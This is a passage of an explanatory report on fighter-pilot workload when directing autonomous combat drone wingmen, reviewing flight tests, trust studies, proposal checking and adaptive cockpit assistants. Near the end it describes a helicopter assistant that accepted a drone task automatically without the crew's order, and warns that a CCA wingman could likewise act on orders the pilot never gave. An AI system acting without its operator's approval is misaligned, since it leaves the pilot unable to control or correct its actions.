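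One of the two CCA designs the Air Force has since chosen for production, the YFQ-42A, was less far along at that point. In February 2026 it carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). The flight was an adequate test of the drone's software, but it didn't show whether a pilot could command the drone while flying a fighter.

Singsit (2026), in *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*, reported an F-35 to MQ-20 command demonstration at Edwards with a datalink that reaches beyond the line of sight. Such a link lets a pilot command a drone over the horizon, where the pilot depends entirely on the display to know what the drone is doing. US Navy F-35 pilots have also used tablets to control CCAs in the Joint Simulation Environment, a high-fidelity simulator, according to NextGen Defense.

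Crewed fighters flew alongside both production designs for the first time in the summer of 2026, but D'Urso points out that the fighters' pilots weren't controlling the wingmen. In October, an F-22 pilot did direct one, a YFQ-44A, which turned the pilot's directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis quotes the Air Force as calling the pilot an airborne "quarterback". Because there was only one wingman, it never had to wait while the pilot helped another, so the flight didn't test the effect of the waiting times that Cummings and Mitchell studied.

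A test reported in November may matter more for workload, although it was mainly about the drones. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes how Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. If CCAs can coordinate with each other, a pilot might give one order to the group, as the German pilots did with their swarms, instead of one to each aircraft. This should work well as long as the group does not have to split up.

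The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit is probably best placed to study how commanding wingmen affects pilots. In a caption about an exercise the unit led at Edwards in April 2026, the U.S. Air Force emphasized early experiments by operators to develop "tactics, techniques and procedures". Pilots who develop tactics soon find out which ones are too much work, and they will drop those even if nobody surveys them about workload. But outsiders can't easily check the pilots' impressions, and such impressions don't help in deciding whether each pilot should have two wingmen or six.

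No workload scores from any of these flights appear to be public. They may never have been collected, or they may be classified, like the number of drones that General Kunkel thought a fighter could control. Technical difficulty is an unlikely reason, since the ACE researchers recorded gaze and physiological signals in jets during real dogfights. In the flights with a stated number of drones, no fighter pilot commanded more than two, so the proposals for three to eight per fighter still depend on simulators and calculations.

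### The experiment still missing

The most useful comparison would have the same pilots fly the same mission alone, with human wingmen and with autonomous wingmen. In the formation study, pilots also flew without drones, but the drones had no tasks to take over from them. In the American and German mission studies, the drones had realistic work, but pilots always flew with them, as they did in the ATACM experiment that Andrews and colleagues modelled.

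It is hard to choose one mission that fairly compares a lone pilot with a formation of four. A mission suited to four aircraft will overwhelm the lone pilot, so almost any help will look like relief, while a mission suited to one aircraft will give the formation too little to do. Researchers could use two missions, a small one that all three groups fly and a larger one that only the formations fly. The small mission would test whether the wingmen save the pilot any work, and the larger one would test whether autonomous wingmen are easier to lead than human ones.

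The human wingmen should be real pilots in linked simulators, because a scripted wingman wouldn't ask difficult questions or volunteer a warning. McMullen and Grass noted that the Navy's F/A-18 simulators can already be linked this way. The researchers should measure the human wingmen's workload as well as the leader's.

Pilots would also need enough practice to get used to the autonomous wingmen. Two days, as in Munich, may or may not be enough. Researchers could find out by having pilots repeat a training mission until their workload ratings and results stop improving. Otherwise, the researchers would be comparing a skill the pilots have used for years with one they learned that week, as the formation study did.

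Three conditions can come in six orders, and equal numbers of pilots should fly each order so that the effects of practice and tiredness cancel out. The number of pilots should therefore be a multiple of six, and probably a fairly large one.

To see why, let *d* be the true difference in workload between two conditions and *s* the standard deviation of that difference from pilot to pilot. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, the number of pilots needed is roughly

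*n* = 7.8 × (*s*/*d*)² + 2

If *s* were 12 points on the NASA-TLX, an invented but plausible figure, detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 14 pilots, and detecting 5 points would take nearly 50. At that value, the differences of five and seven points that the Munich researchers found with eight pilots could easily be due to chance. An experiment with eight pilots that found no difference between human and autonomous wingmen would be just as inconclusive.

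Fifty fighter pilots are hard to recruit, but each pilot can fly more missions. Averaging several missions in each condition makes each pilot's score steadier and so reduces *s*, though not to zero, because some pilots will find drones harder than others do. Mansikka and Virtanen collected ratings for hundreds of simulated missions from 20 pilots, so an experiment of this size is feasible if the missions fit into training the pilots have to do anyway.

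The human and autonomous wingmen should also make comparable mistakes. Experimenters could have both report the wrong aircraft as the target, then compare the leader's recovery times to see whether an error is harder to spot when it comes from software. If only the machines made mistakes, the experiment would be biased against them, and if no wingman did, it would omit the part of the job that human-factors researchers worry about most.

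Simulators can't reproduce hard turns or real danger, so a few live flights would still be worthwhile. A handful of the same pilots could fly a shortened mission in each of the three conditions, which would be enough to show whether the conditions rank in the same order of difficulty as in the simulator.

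## Checking what the wingmen report and propose

Even a wingman that needs no help with flying can be wrong about what it has found. It may report a decoy as a missile launcher, or give the wrong position for a real launcher. Someone still has to judge these reports before acting on them, and Air Force policy requires a human decision before a CCA fires.

People sometimes overlook problems that automation fails to flag, or act on its wrong advice. Researchers have found both mistakes in aviation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

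### A proposal every 90 seconds

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at the French air force academy of how well aircrew judge proposed targets while flying. Forty military aircrew, aged 24 on average, flew a fighter in virtual reality for 15 minutes, keeping low and following the terrain. Every 90 seconds, a sound and a yellow flash announced a proposal. A cockpit display then showed an image like a targeting pod's, with a target, a reference point and a short statement of where the target lay relative to that point. The aircrew had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong.

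This is hard because left and right in the picture depend on which way the camera faces. If the camera faces south and shows a launcher to the left of a bridge, the launcher is east of the bridge. The pilot has to work that out while flying clear of hills.

After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew trained for 45 minutes at an ordinary computer, judging 160 more proposals and finding out each time whether they had been right. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours after the first flight.

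| Group and flight | Wrong answers | Time per answer | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group, before training | 48% | 7.5 s | 14.0 |
| Trained group, after training | 25% | 6.0 s | 12.5 |
| Untrained group, first flight | 51% | 7.9 s | 14.4 |
| Untrained group, second flight | 43% | 7.1 s | 13.2 |

On the first flight, both groups did about as well as a coin toss. They spent nearly eight seconds on each check and filtered out almost nothing. Some of them may have run out of time instead of guessing, since the average answer took three-quarters of the time allowed and the paper doesn't explain how late replies were counted.

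Training cut the errors nearly in half. The untrained group improved much less, and its improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). But the trained aircrew still misjudged one proposal in four.

Rated workload fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the training made people better at the task without making the flight feel easier. Hurault and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflected the whole mission, which is plausible because the ten answers took only about 75 seconds of a 15-minute flight. The ratings covered only four of the six NASA-TLX scales, so they can't be compared with workload scores from other experiments.

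The response times give a rough estimate of how much of a pilot's time wingmen's proposals would take. Before training, an answer took 7.5 to 7.9 seconds out of every 90, or nearly 9 per cent of the pilot's time. Four wingmen sending proposals at the same rate would take up about a third of it. After training, they would still take up about 26 per cent. In the invented ten-minute fight used earlier, a pilot flying alone had 40 per cent of their attention free. Answering proposals from four wingmen would leave an untrained pilot about 6 per cent for giving orders and dealing with anything unexpected.

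The checks could have disrupted the flying less than estimated, because the aircrew presumably glanced at the terrain while they were deciding. The disruption could also have been greater, because it takes time to pick up the flying again after an interruption. The checks may also have made the flying less accurate, but the paper gives no results for accuracy.

Proposals may also arrive together. If all four wingmen sent one at once, a trained pilot would need 24 seconds to answer them and would meet the ten-second limit only for the first.

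In the experiment, a program produced the statements at fixed intervals. The aircrew had no simulated wingmen to command, and they couldn't ask for a second picture or learn which wingman tended to be right. The study therefore measured the demands of one kind of judgement, not the workload of leading a formation.

An air force also wouldn't buy a wingman that was wrong half the time. A more reliable one would leave the pilot fewer errors to catch, but the experiments on complacency suggest that the pilot might catch a smaller share of them.

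### When the confidence score is wrong

A wingman could make its reports and proposals easier to judge by including a confidence figure. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when that figure is misleading. They work for CAE, the simulation and training company that paid for the study.

Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, with about 1,600 flying hours on average, and the other half had almost no flying experience. They flew missions against air defences in an F-16 simulator and controlled four CCAs from a tablet. Each mission contained five contacts, each either a real target or a decoy. The system fused the four CCAs' sensor data into one confidence score per contact, from 0 to 100 per cent. Participants were to treat any score above 80 as a recommendation to attack, but they could also open each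 CCA's own readings to check the score. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

The experimenters decided which scores were accurate. One mission had five accurate scores and another had five misleading ones. A third began with three accurate scores and ended with two misleading ones, and the fourth did the reverse.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. It averaged 3.82 in the two missions that started with accurate scores and 2.37 in the two that started with misleading ones. Participants also followed many more of the recommendations and identified many more contacts correctly when the early scores were accurate.

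The result that matters most for the value of checking is that participants identified fewer contacts correctly with misleading scores than with accurate ones. They evidently noticed that something was wrong with the misleading scores, since they trusted them less and followed them less often. But their suspicion didn't make up for the bad information, even though they could look at the underlying readings and learned the truth after every decision. The paper doesn't report how often they opened the readings or how long that took, so we don't know how much extra work their suspicion caused.

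Scielzo and Lin concluded that people settled on a level of trust at the start of a mission, and that it didn't change significantly when the scores got better or worse partway through. Trust seemed to reset with each new mission. If they are right, a pilot who has seen three good scores will be too ready to believe the fourth, while one who has seen three bad scores will waste time doubting good ones.

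This finding is less secure than it looks. The mission that began with three accurate scores also had more accurate scores than misleading ones overall, so average trust may only reflect how many scores were accurate. The paper also describes two of the four missions differently in its text and its design table, though only the text's version fits the trust ratings.

An earlier CAE experiment was a better test of early errors because it used equal amounts of good and bad advice. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues had 28 people direct four or eight drones to find survivors of a tornado and bring them supplies. The system suggested routes, switching between good and poor advice every three minutes. People who started a mission with poor advice rejected more of the good advice throughout the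 mission. But average trust ratings didn't differ between the missions, so it's unclear how long a bad start affects trust itself.

People in that experiment opened 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, and accepted fewer than 3 per cent unread. Even after looking, they accepted some of the poor routes, which could lead a drone out of the search area or through smoke marked on the map. Hartzler and colleagues thought people checked so often because the workload was fairly low. A fighter pilot is unlikely to have as much time to check in the missile phase.

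The later F-16 study was meant to show how workload affects these decisions, but it produced little evidence. In two of the four missions, participants had to fly around fishing boats that turned hostile. In only one mission, people who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations (r = −0.51) and identified fewer contacts correctly (r = −0.45). Scielzo and Lin suspected that the boats hadn't made the task hard enough. The correlations in that one mission are also hard to interpret, because a high workload may have caused mistakes, or people who knew they had done badly may have rated the mission as harder.

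The main results also combined pilots with people who could barely fly. The pilots scored higher on one of three questionnaires about general trust in technology, but they were about 17 years older on average, so the difference may have little to do with flying.

### One faulty wingman among four

A pilot who catches one wingman in a mistake might start checking the others more closely too. Psychologists call this spread of distrust the pull-down effect.

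*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues looked for this effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four CCAs in a cockpit simulator, and in four of the scenarios one CCA was faulty. The pilots watched the CCAs for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one CCA to strike a ground target.

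Pilots reported a higher workload with the faulty CCA than with the reliable ones, but the faulty CCA didn't significantly reduce their trust in the others. This is encouraging because it suggests that a pilot can give extra attention to the wingman that needs it without becoming suspicious of the whole formation.

With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a small pull-down effect, and Lyons wanted others to repeat it. The pilots also knew that spotting errors was part of their job. The result doesn't show whether they would have noticed the faulty CCA while fighting an enemy themselves.

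Workload was also lower when trust was higher. Reliable wingmen may have needed little attention, or pilots who trusted them may have checked them less.

When one of four wingmen fails, whether the pilot should keep trusting the other three depends on the cause. A broken sensor affects a single aircraft, but a flaw in shared software could affect all four. If the flaw is shared, a pilot who judges each wingman on its own record would be wrong to trust the other three. To tell which kind of failure it is, the pilot has to diagnose the fault during the mission, which adds to the workload.

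### The cost of an explanation

Designers often propose that autonomous systems explain their decisions so that people can judge them. But the pilot then has to read each explanation, and a formation can produce several at once.

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this with recordings of four small drones on a search mission. Whenever a drone changed its behaviour, the screen showed why, for instance that it was flying lower because of mist. Some of these reports were false. They analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one of five 90-second recordings, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

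The online workers reported more workload when two drones had an event to explain instead of one. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 for the two recordings with one event, and between 74 and 86 for the three recordings with two events at once. But the second explanation always came with a second event, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra workload came from the explanation itself.

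More detailed explanations didn't raise workload further. For two similar recordings, the median workload was 84.5 with detailed explanations and 86 with brief ones. But the detail seems to have made the events harder to understand. Of the workers who saw the detailed version, 48 per cent understood both events, compared with 64 per cent for the brief version. With 78 people spread over five recordings, a few individuals may account for that gap.

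The viewers also checked less thoroughly when they had more to check. With one event, more than 80 per cent of the online workers looked at the drone's video to confirm its report, or wanted to. When two drones reported events and one of them was wrong, most workers looked at one video but only about 20 per cent looked at both. Even among the seven experienced viewers, five believed a drone that wrongly reported finding a person.

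Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations made people more inclined to believe the drones. That may be true, but their experiment couldn't test it because no group went without explanations.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For a CCA, a picture of the launcher would probably be more useful than a paragraph on how the software weighed its sensors.

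One such aid could be a compass lined up with the picture. In the French experiment, the feedback screen used during training had one, which made it easier to see where the target lay, but the display in the simulated cockpit did not. Adding one there might make each check faster and more accurate, even for an untrained pilot, though nobody has tested this.

### Checking costs time, trusting passes on errors

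Checking a proposal takes some of the pilot's attention, but any error in it gets through if the pilot accepts it unchecked. The following example compares these two effects using the results of the trained French aircrew. Four wingmen each make ten proposals in a 15-minute mission. Of the 40 proposals, 36 are good and four are bad, a split invented for this example. The pilot takes six seconds to judge each proposal and misjudges a quarter of the good ones and a quarter of the bad ones.

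| What the pilot does | Time spent | Bad proposals accepted | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 s | 4 | 0 |
| Checks everything | 240 s | 1 | 9 |
| Checks the ten with the lowest confidence scores, which include three bad ones | 60 s | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Checks the same number, but the scores are no better than chance | 60 s | 3.25 | 2.25 |

Checking everything takes more than a quarter of the mission. That isn't unusual for work with AI, though fighter pilots have less time to spare. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on AI programming tools, cites a study in which people spent 22.4 per cent of their time checking.

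By spending those four minutes on checking, the pilot stops three bad proposals but also rejects nine good ones. So even if checking took no time, it would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad proposal did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is surely true when a wingman proposes to fire at an aircraft that may be friendly. It's probably not true when a wingman proposes to search the next valley, so a sensible pilot would let most proposals of that kind through.

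Untrained aircrew would do far worse. At their first-flight error rate of about 50 per cent, they would spend more than 300 seconds checking, yet still accept two of the four bad proposals and reject half of the good ones.

If the confidence scores are meaningful, checking only the doubtful proposals looks like the best option in the table, since it stops more than half of the bad ones in a quarter of the time needed to check every proposal. If the scores are no better than chance, the pilot spends the same minute checking and still accepts about three of the four bad proposals. The pilot is relying on the scores to decide what to check, and the F-16 study shows how misleading scores affect people's decisions.

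The rule that a human must approve every weapon release formally removes the choice of whether to check, but it doesn't determine how carefully the human looks. A pilot under attack could approve a request in a second without examining the picture, and that would still count as a human decision.

Busy people seem more willing to accept help from automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer, any of which could be automated. When their performance slipped, the system suggested switching the automation on. They were more likely to agree when they had reported a high workload.

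They also used the automation about as much when it was 70 per cent accurate as when it was 90 per cent accurate, although the less accurate version made three times as many errors. The automation improved their scores but didn't lower their workload ratings, perhaps because they kept monitoring it. Their answers to questionnaires about trust didn't predict how much they used it. Trust ratings like those in the F-16 study may therefore be poor predictors of how often pilots will check their wingmen.

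It's less clear that time pressure itself makes people trust automation more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites one study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less.

Training may help people resist bad advice even when they must decide quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After allowing for differences such as age and AI experience, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education.

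Military training could explain the difference, but the public took the test three years earlier, when people knew less about AI. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes cases where people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

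The cadets also made up their own minds before they saw the advice, an advantage that a busy pilot would lack. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first is a known way to reduce over-reliance. But a pilot who did this would have to study the picture and reach a conclusion before looking at the wingman's. That may be worth doing for a single missile shot. With 40 proposals in 15 minutes, the pilot would be doing the wingmen's analysis as well as flying the fighter.

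## Assistance that adjusts to the pilot's workload

If wingmen briefly overload the pilot at the worst time, one remedy is adaptive automation, software that detects the overload and takes over some of the work. It changes how much it does as the pilot's state changes, whereas an ordinary autopilot does whatever the pilot has switched on.

The system runs in a loop. Sensors record the pilot's physical signals and actions, and software uses the recordings to estimate workload. When the estimated workload is too high, the software takes over a task, simplifies it or holds back messages. When the workload falls, it hands the task back. An error at any of these steps can leave the pilot busier than before.

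### What a heartbeat can reveal

Engineers have made good progress on the sensors. In *Measuring Pilot Physiology During In-Flight Training and Implications for Real-Time Monitoring*, Yue, Andres and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity and other signals during extreme manoeuvres in real aircraft and judged the brain recordings acceptable. They left open how useful such data are for assessing a pilot's state.

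Sensors still fail, though. In the F/A-18 formation study, chest straps gave recordings too patchy to use, even in simulators that didn't move. If an assistant loses its signal in a hard turn, it must either rely on an old estimate of the pilot's workload or stop helping, and the pilot may not know which it is doing.

Estimating workload from good signals is harder than collecting them. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Physiological Data in Small-N Aviation Human Factors Research* (2025) describes an experiment at Oklahoma State University in which five pilots each made four 15-minute simulator flights, with automation on or off. For part of each flight, they also listened to sounds and judged whether each one matched the previous sound or, in the harder version, the one before that. The researchers recorded heart rate, breathing and a workload estimate that commercial software derived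 from brain activity.

They then used a Bayesian model to predict each signal for each pilot. The model combined the pilot's own readings with the group's, which makes good use of a small sample. They tested it on readings they had held back.

| Signal | Average prediction error, by pilot | New readings inside the model's 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 8–10% | 66–85% |
| Brain-based workload estimate | 25–38% | 32–81% |
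| Breathing rate | 11–51% | 36–85% |

Heart rate was the most predictable signal, but none of the 95 per cent ranges contained about 95 per cent of new readings, as well-calibrated ranges should. An assistant that relied on such ranges would underestimate the uncertainty in its predictions.

The model also predicted heart rate from the difficulty of the flight, whereas an assistant would have to infer the difficulty from the heart rate. For example, if a pilot's heart rate averaged 75 beats a minute in easy flying and 78 in hard flying, with a standard deviation of 8 in each, a reading of 78 would be only about 7 per cent more likely in hard flying than in easy flying. That reading alone would give the assistant almost no information about how hard the flight was.

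Averaging many readings helps, but it takes time. The Oklahoma researchers averaged heart rate over 30 seconds. In that time, the two sides in a beyond-visual-range fight get ten miles closer. Heart rate also responds to things other than workload. It was highest, on average, when the pilots did the harder listening task with the automation on, though one pilot didn't follow this pattern. Software that treated a fast pulse as a sign of overload might have added more automation.

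Even a fairly accurate detector would often flag overload wrongly, because overload is rare. Suppose a pilot is overloaded for one minute of a ten-minute fight, or six of its 60 ten-second intervals. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the overloaded intervals and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others would flag about five of each, so about half of its interventions would interrupt a pilot who was coping.

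### Reading the task list instead

Software can also estimate workload from the pilot's current and remaining tasks. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant of this kind, built at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and tested with trained military helicopter pilots in a simulator. One pilot flew the helicopter while the other, the commander, planned the mission and directed several reconnaissance drones, a job much like a battle manager's.

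The assistant has a model of the crew's tasks and how much each one demands of eight mental resources, such as hearing words or moving the hands. It works out what each pilot is doing from their gaze, button presses and speech. It adds up the demands and the conflicts between them, as the Predator model did, and then simulates the rest of the mission plan to look for peaks in workload.

This method identifies the cause of a workload peak. A heart monitor can't do that, so it doesn't show whether the software should take over the radio or the checklist. But the forecast depends on the plan, which an enemy can disrupt at any moment. The demand scores may also be wrong. For the pilots who supervised delivery drones, a similar task model predicted about three times the workload that body sensors indicated.

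Brand and Schulte wanted the assistant to leave the crew alone for as long as possible. It looks for a neglected task, a coming peak in workload or a sudden event such as a threatened drone, and first checks whether the crew is already dealing with it. If they aren't but have spare capacity, it alerts them to the problem. If they have no spare capacity, it simplifies the work, for instance by offering a solution they can accept with one button. It takes over a task only when the crew can't handle it and the risk is high.

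In one test flight, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy taking off and finding the helicopter's position on the map, and hadn't finished the checklist for switching on the electronic defences, which the assistant then completed. The pilot rated this help six out of seven for support and five out of seven for how clear the assistant's strategy was.

On another occasion, the commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next part of the route. The assistant had the planning software propose the task, then accepted the proposal automatically because it was urgent. The pilot found this very helpful. But with a CCA, the same kind of help would send a wingman off on an order the pilot had never given. A pilot who noticed the wingman turning would have to work out whether it had malfunctioned or the assistant had redirected it.

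Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions with the crews, who found 87 per cent of them useful and 93 per cent the right kind of help for the situation. The crews considered the timing appropriate in 78 per cent of cases, and in the same share they clearly understood what kind of help they were getting. The assistant did too much in 11 per cent of cases and too little in 14 per cent.

The assistant also prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. Those rescues are good evidence that it can correct mistakes, but they aren't much help in judging workload, because a pilot who forgets the landing gear isn't giving it any attention. The crews never flew without the assistant for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether it made their work easier overall.

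### The fast-jet version

The same institute has tried a simpler form of help in a fighter cockpit. In Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, the software estimates what the pilot knows instead of how busy the pilot is. It assumes that the pilot's knowledge of, say, altitude dates from their last look at the altitude display. It then calculates how far that knowledge has fallen behind:

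deviation = 1 − e^(−*d*/*c*)

Here *d* is the gap between the current altitude and the one the pilot last saw, and *c* is a gap that would matter for the task, which the researchers set at 200 feet. The deviation is zero when the pilot is up to date and approaches one as the gap grows. If it stays above 0.6 (a gap of about 183 feet) for two seconds, a computer voice says "altitude".

Ten pilots, half of them professionals, flew one half-hour session without alerts and then one with them. With alerts, they noticed changes faster and performed better on tasks where they couldn't predict the change. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the alerts always came in the second session. The pilots' opinions were mixed, partly because of false alarms. A pilot who has just pulled back on the stick knows without looking at the display that the aircraft is climbing, but the software doesn't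 take that into account.

To adapt the idea to combat, the researchers interviewed eight fighter pilots about the decisions they make and the information each decision requires. *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement* (Schwerd and Schulte) describes how three German fighter pilots then tried 12 kinds of cue in simulated missions, some of which included commanding drones. The pilots generally liked the cues, especially those on the tactical map. But they ignored them as soon as workload was high, and often couldn't remember afterwards that a cue had appeared.

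The design made this worse because a pilot who concentrates on one hard task stops looking at everything else, so the software calculates that their awareness is falling and issues more cues. The busiest pilot therefore gets the most messages, which is an example of what Wiener called clumsy automation. Schwerd and Schulte accepted that the cues might add to the workload, and suggested delaying them until the pilot finishes the task, or interrupting more forcefully when the matter is critical.

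Some pilots also stopped checking a display because they expected to hear a voice alert for anything important. That saves effort while the eye tracker works, but if it fails, the pilot no longer gets the cues and is out of the habit of checking the display.

### Who decides on the handover

Once the software has chosen a task to take over, it can ask the pilot first or take it without asking. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios as instructed, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks.

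The researchers considered it technically infeasible for now to adjust assistance using body signals, so they used a task model with a workload score for each of 192 combinations of tasks. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose removal would help most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the software picked a task to give back. The two thresholds should stop a system from taking and returning the same task every few seconds.

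The automation was designed to score about 80 per cent on most tasks, roughly what a novice would achieve, so handing over a task could mean it was done less well. Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions in varying order. In two of them, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the other two, the software moved tasks back and forth and the pilot couldn't stop it. With each method, pilots had one session with a plain display and one with an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds and let them adjust some of the rules.

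| | Plain display, pilot decides | Plain display, forced | Explanatory display, pilot decides | Explanatory display, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radio task score | 62 | 48 | 77 | 41 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0–1) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
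| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 12% | 18% | 14% | 33% |

When pilots made the decision, they understood the situation better and scored much higher on the radio task. The radio result is plausibly due to forced handovers, which could give the pilot the radio halfway through a message. The difference in understanding may come partly from the test itself, because one question was which tasks had been automated. A pilot who has just made the switch will remember that more easily.

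Vogl and colleagues also concluded that pilots trusted the automation more when they chose to use it. The evidence comes mostly from where the pilots looked, since their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly differed. After forced takeovers, they kept watching the automated fuel task about twice as much as when they had chosen the automation, so help they hadn't asked for gave them more supervising to do.

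The findings on explanations are much less clear. The researchers combined ten measures of workload and found that the explanatory display increased it (*p* = 0.002), which they attributed to poorer multitasking and monitoring of the lights. They recommended plain displays for demanding flights. But by their own averages, multitasking efficiency and the score for the lights were both higher with the explanatory display. So was anticipation of what comes next, although they reported it as better with the plain display.

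The researchers reversed the sign of some scores so that a higher number always meant more workload. Either they misread the reversed scores or the published averages are wrong. Until they establish which, the study is weak evidence for removing explanations from a cockpit.

Neither the display nor the handover method made a significant difference to pilots' NASA-TLX scores or to the ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the task. The pilots had adaptive automation in every session, so the study can't show whether it reduced their workload.

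A less drastic design is a display that always lists the pending tasks and shows whether the pilot or the machine should do each one. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested such a display with 19 commercial pilots. The software can assign tasks according to the pilot's current performance, but the pilot can change the assignments.

Handing a task back to the pilot is hardest when the task is still in progress. After the Munich assistant has lowered the landing gear, the pilot only needs to know that it is down, which the assistant announces aloud and adds to a list. But a pilot who takes back control of a wingman halfway through an attack needs to know its target, its remaining weapons and what the assistant has already told it to do, and has to absorb all this just after being overloaded.

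### Relief, or one more machine to supervise

One experiment, reported in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), did include flights without assistance. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a strike mission while avoiding missile defences and using information from a drone. On other flights, they had either a simple autopilot they could switch on or an AI that suggested when it should take over the flying. They could refuse the AI's suggestions.

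| | No assistance | Simple autopilot | AI suggests takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Strikes missed | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

These preliminary results favour the AI, but the simple autopilot achieved more than half of the AI's reduction in workload and most of its improvement in strikes. Participants flew the three versions in the same order twice, on nearly identical missions, so the flights with the AI came on average two flights later than those without help. Practice alone could explain the AI's small advantage over the autopilot. The AI took over flying the participants' own aircraft, which is simpler to hand over than managing several wingmen.

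An assistant for a pilot with wingmen has to save more of the pilot's attention than it uses when the workload is highest. In the earlier invented example, the missile phase required 72 seconds of attention in a minute. If an assistant takes over 20 seconds of that work but makes three suggestions that each take the pilot three seconds to consider, the load falls to 61 seconds, which is still too much. If it takes over the work without asking, the load falls to 52 seconds, but it rises to 62 if the pilot is surprised and spends ten seconds finding out what happened.

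The assistant can't take over all of the pilot's work in that minute. A human must approve every weapon release, so software can prepare the decision or delay a less urgent message, but it can't make the decision for an overloaded pilot.

Reordering the pilot's tasks may therefore be more useful than taking them over. An assistant that predicts a busy missile phase could prompt the pilot to choose fallback targets during the patrol, when the wingmen leave the pilot plenty of spare attention. The pilot would still make every decision and would not have to check tasks the assistant had taken over. If the fight develops differently, however, the early decisions could be wasted.

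Researchers could test whether an adaptive assistant relieves pilots by having them fly equivalent missions with the same wingmen under three conditions: no assistant, the adaptive assistant, and automation that switches on and off at times copied from another pilot's flight. The copied schedule provides the same amount of help but ignores the pilot's own state. If it works as well as the adaptive assistant, sensing and estimating the pilot's state adds no benefit, and a simpler system would be enough.

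The researchers should measure workload in the busiest minute, how long pilots look at the assistant and the tasks it has taken, and how quickly they resume a task the assistant hands back. If the busiest minute becomes easier and pilots resume tasks quickly, the assistant is relieving them. If the workload stays the same and pilots watch the assistant instead of the wingmen, they have one more machine to supervise. Some flights should include a needless takeover and a sensor failure, because an assistant that helps when its estimates are right could still add to the pilot's workload in the busiest minute when they are wrong.
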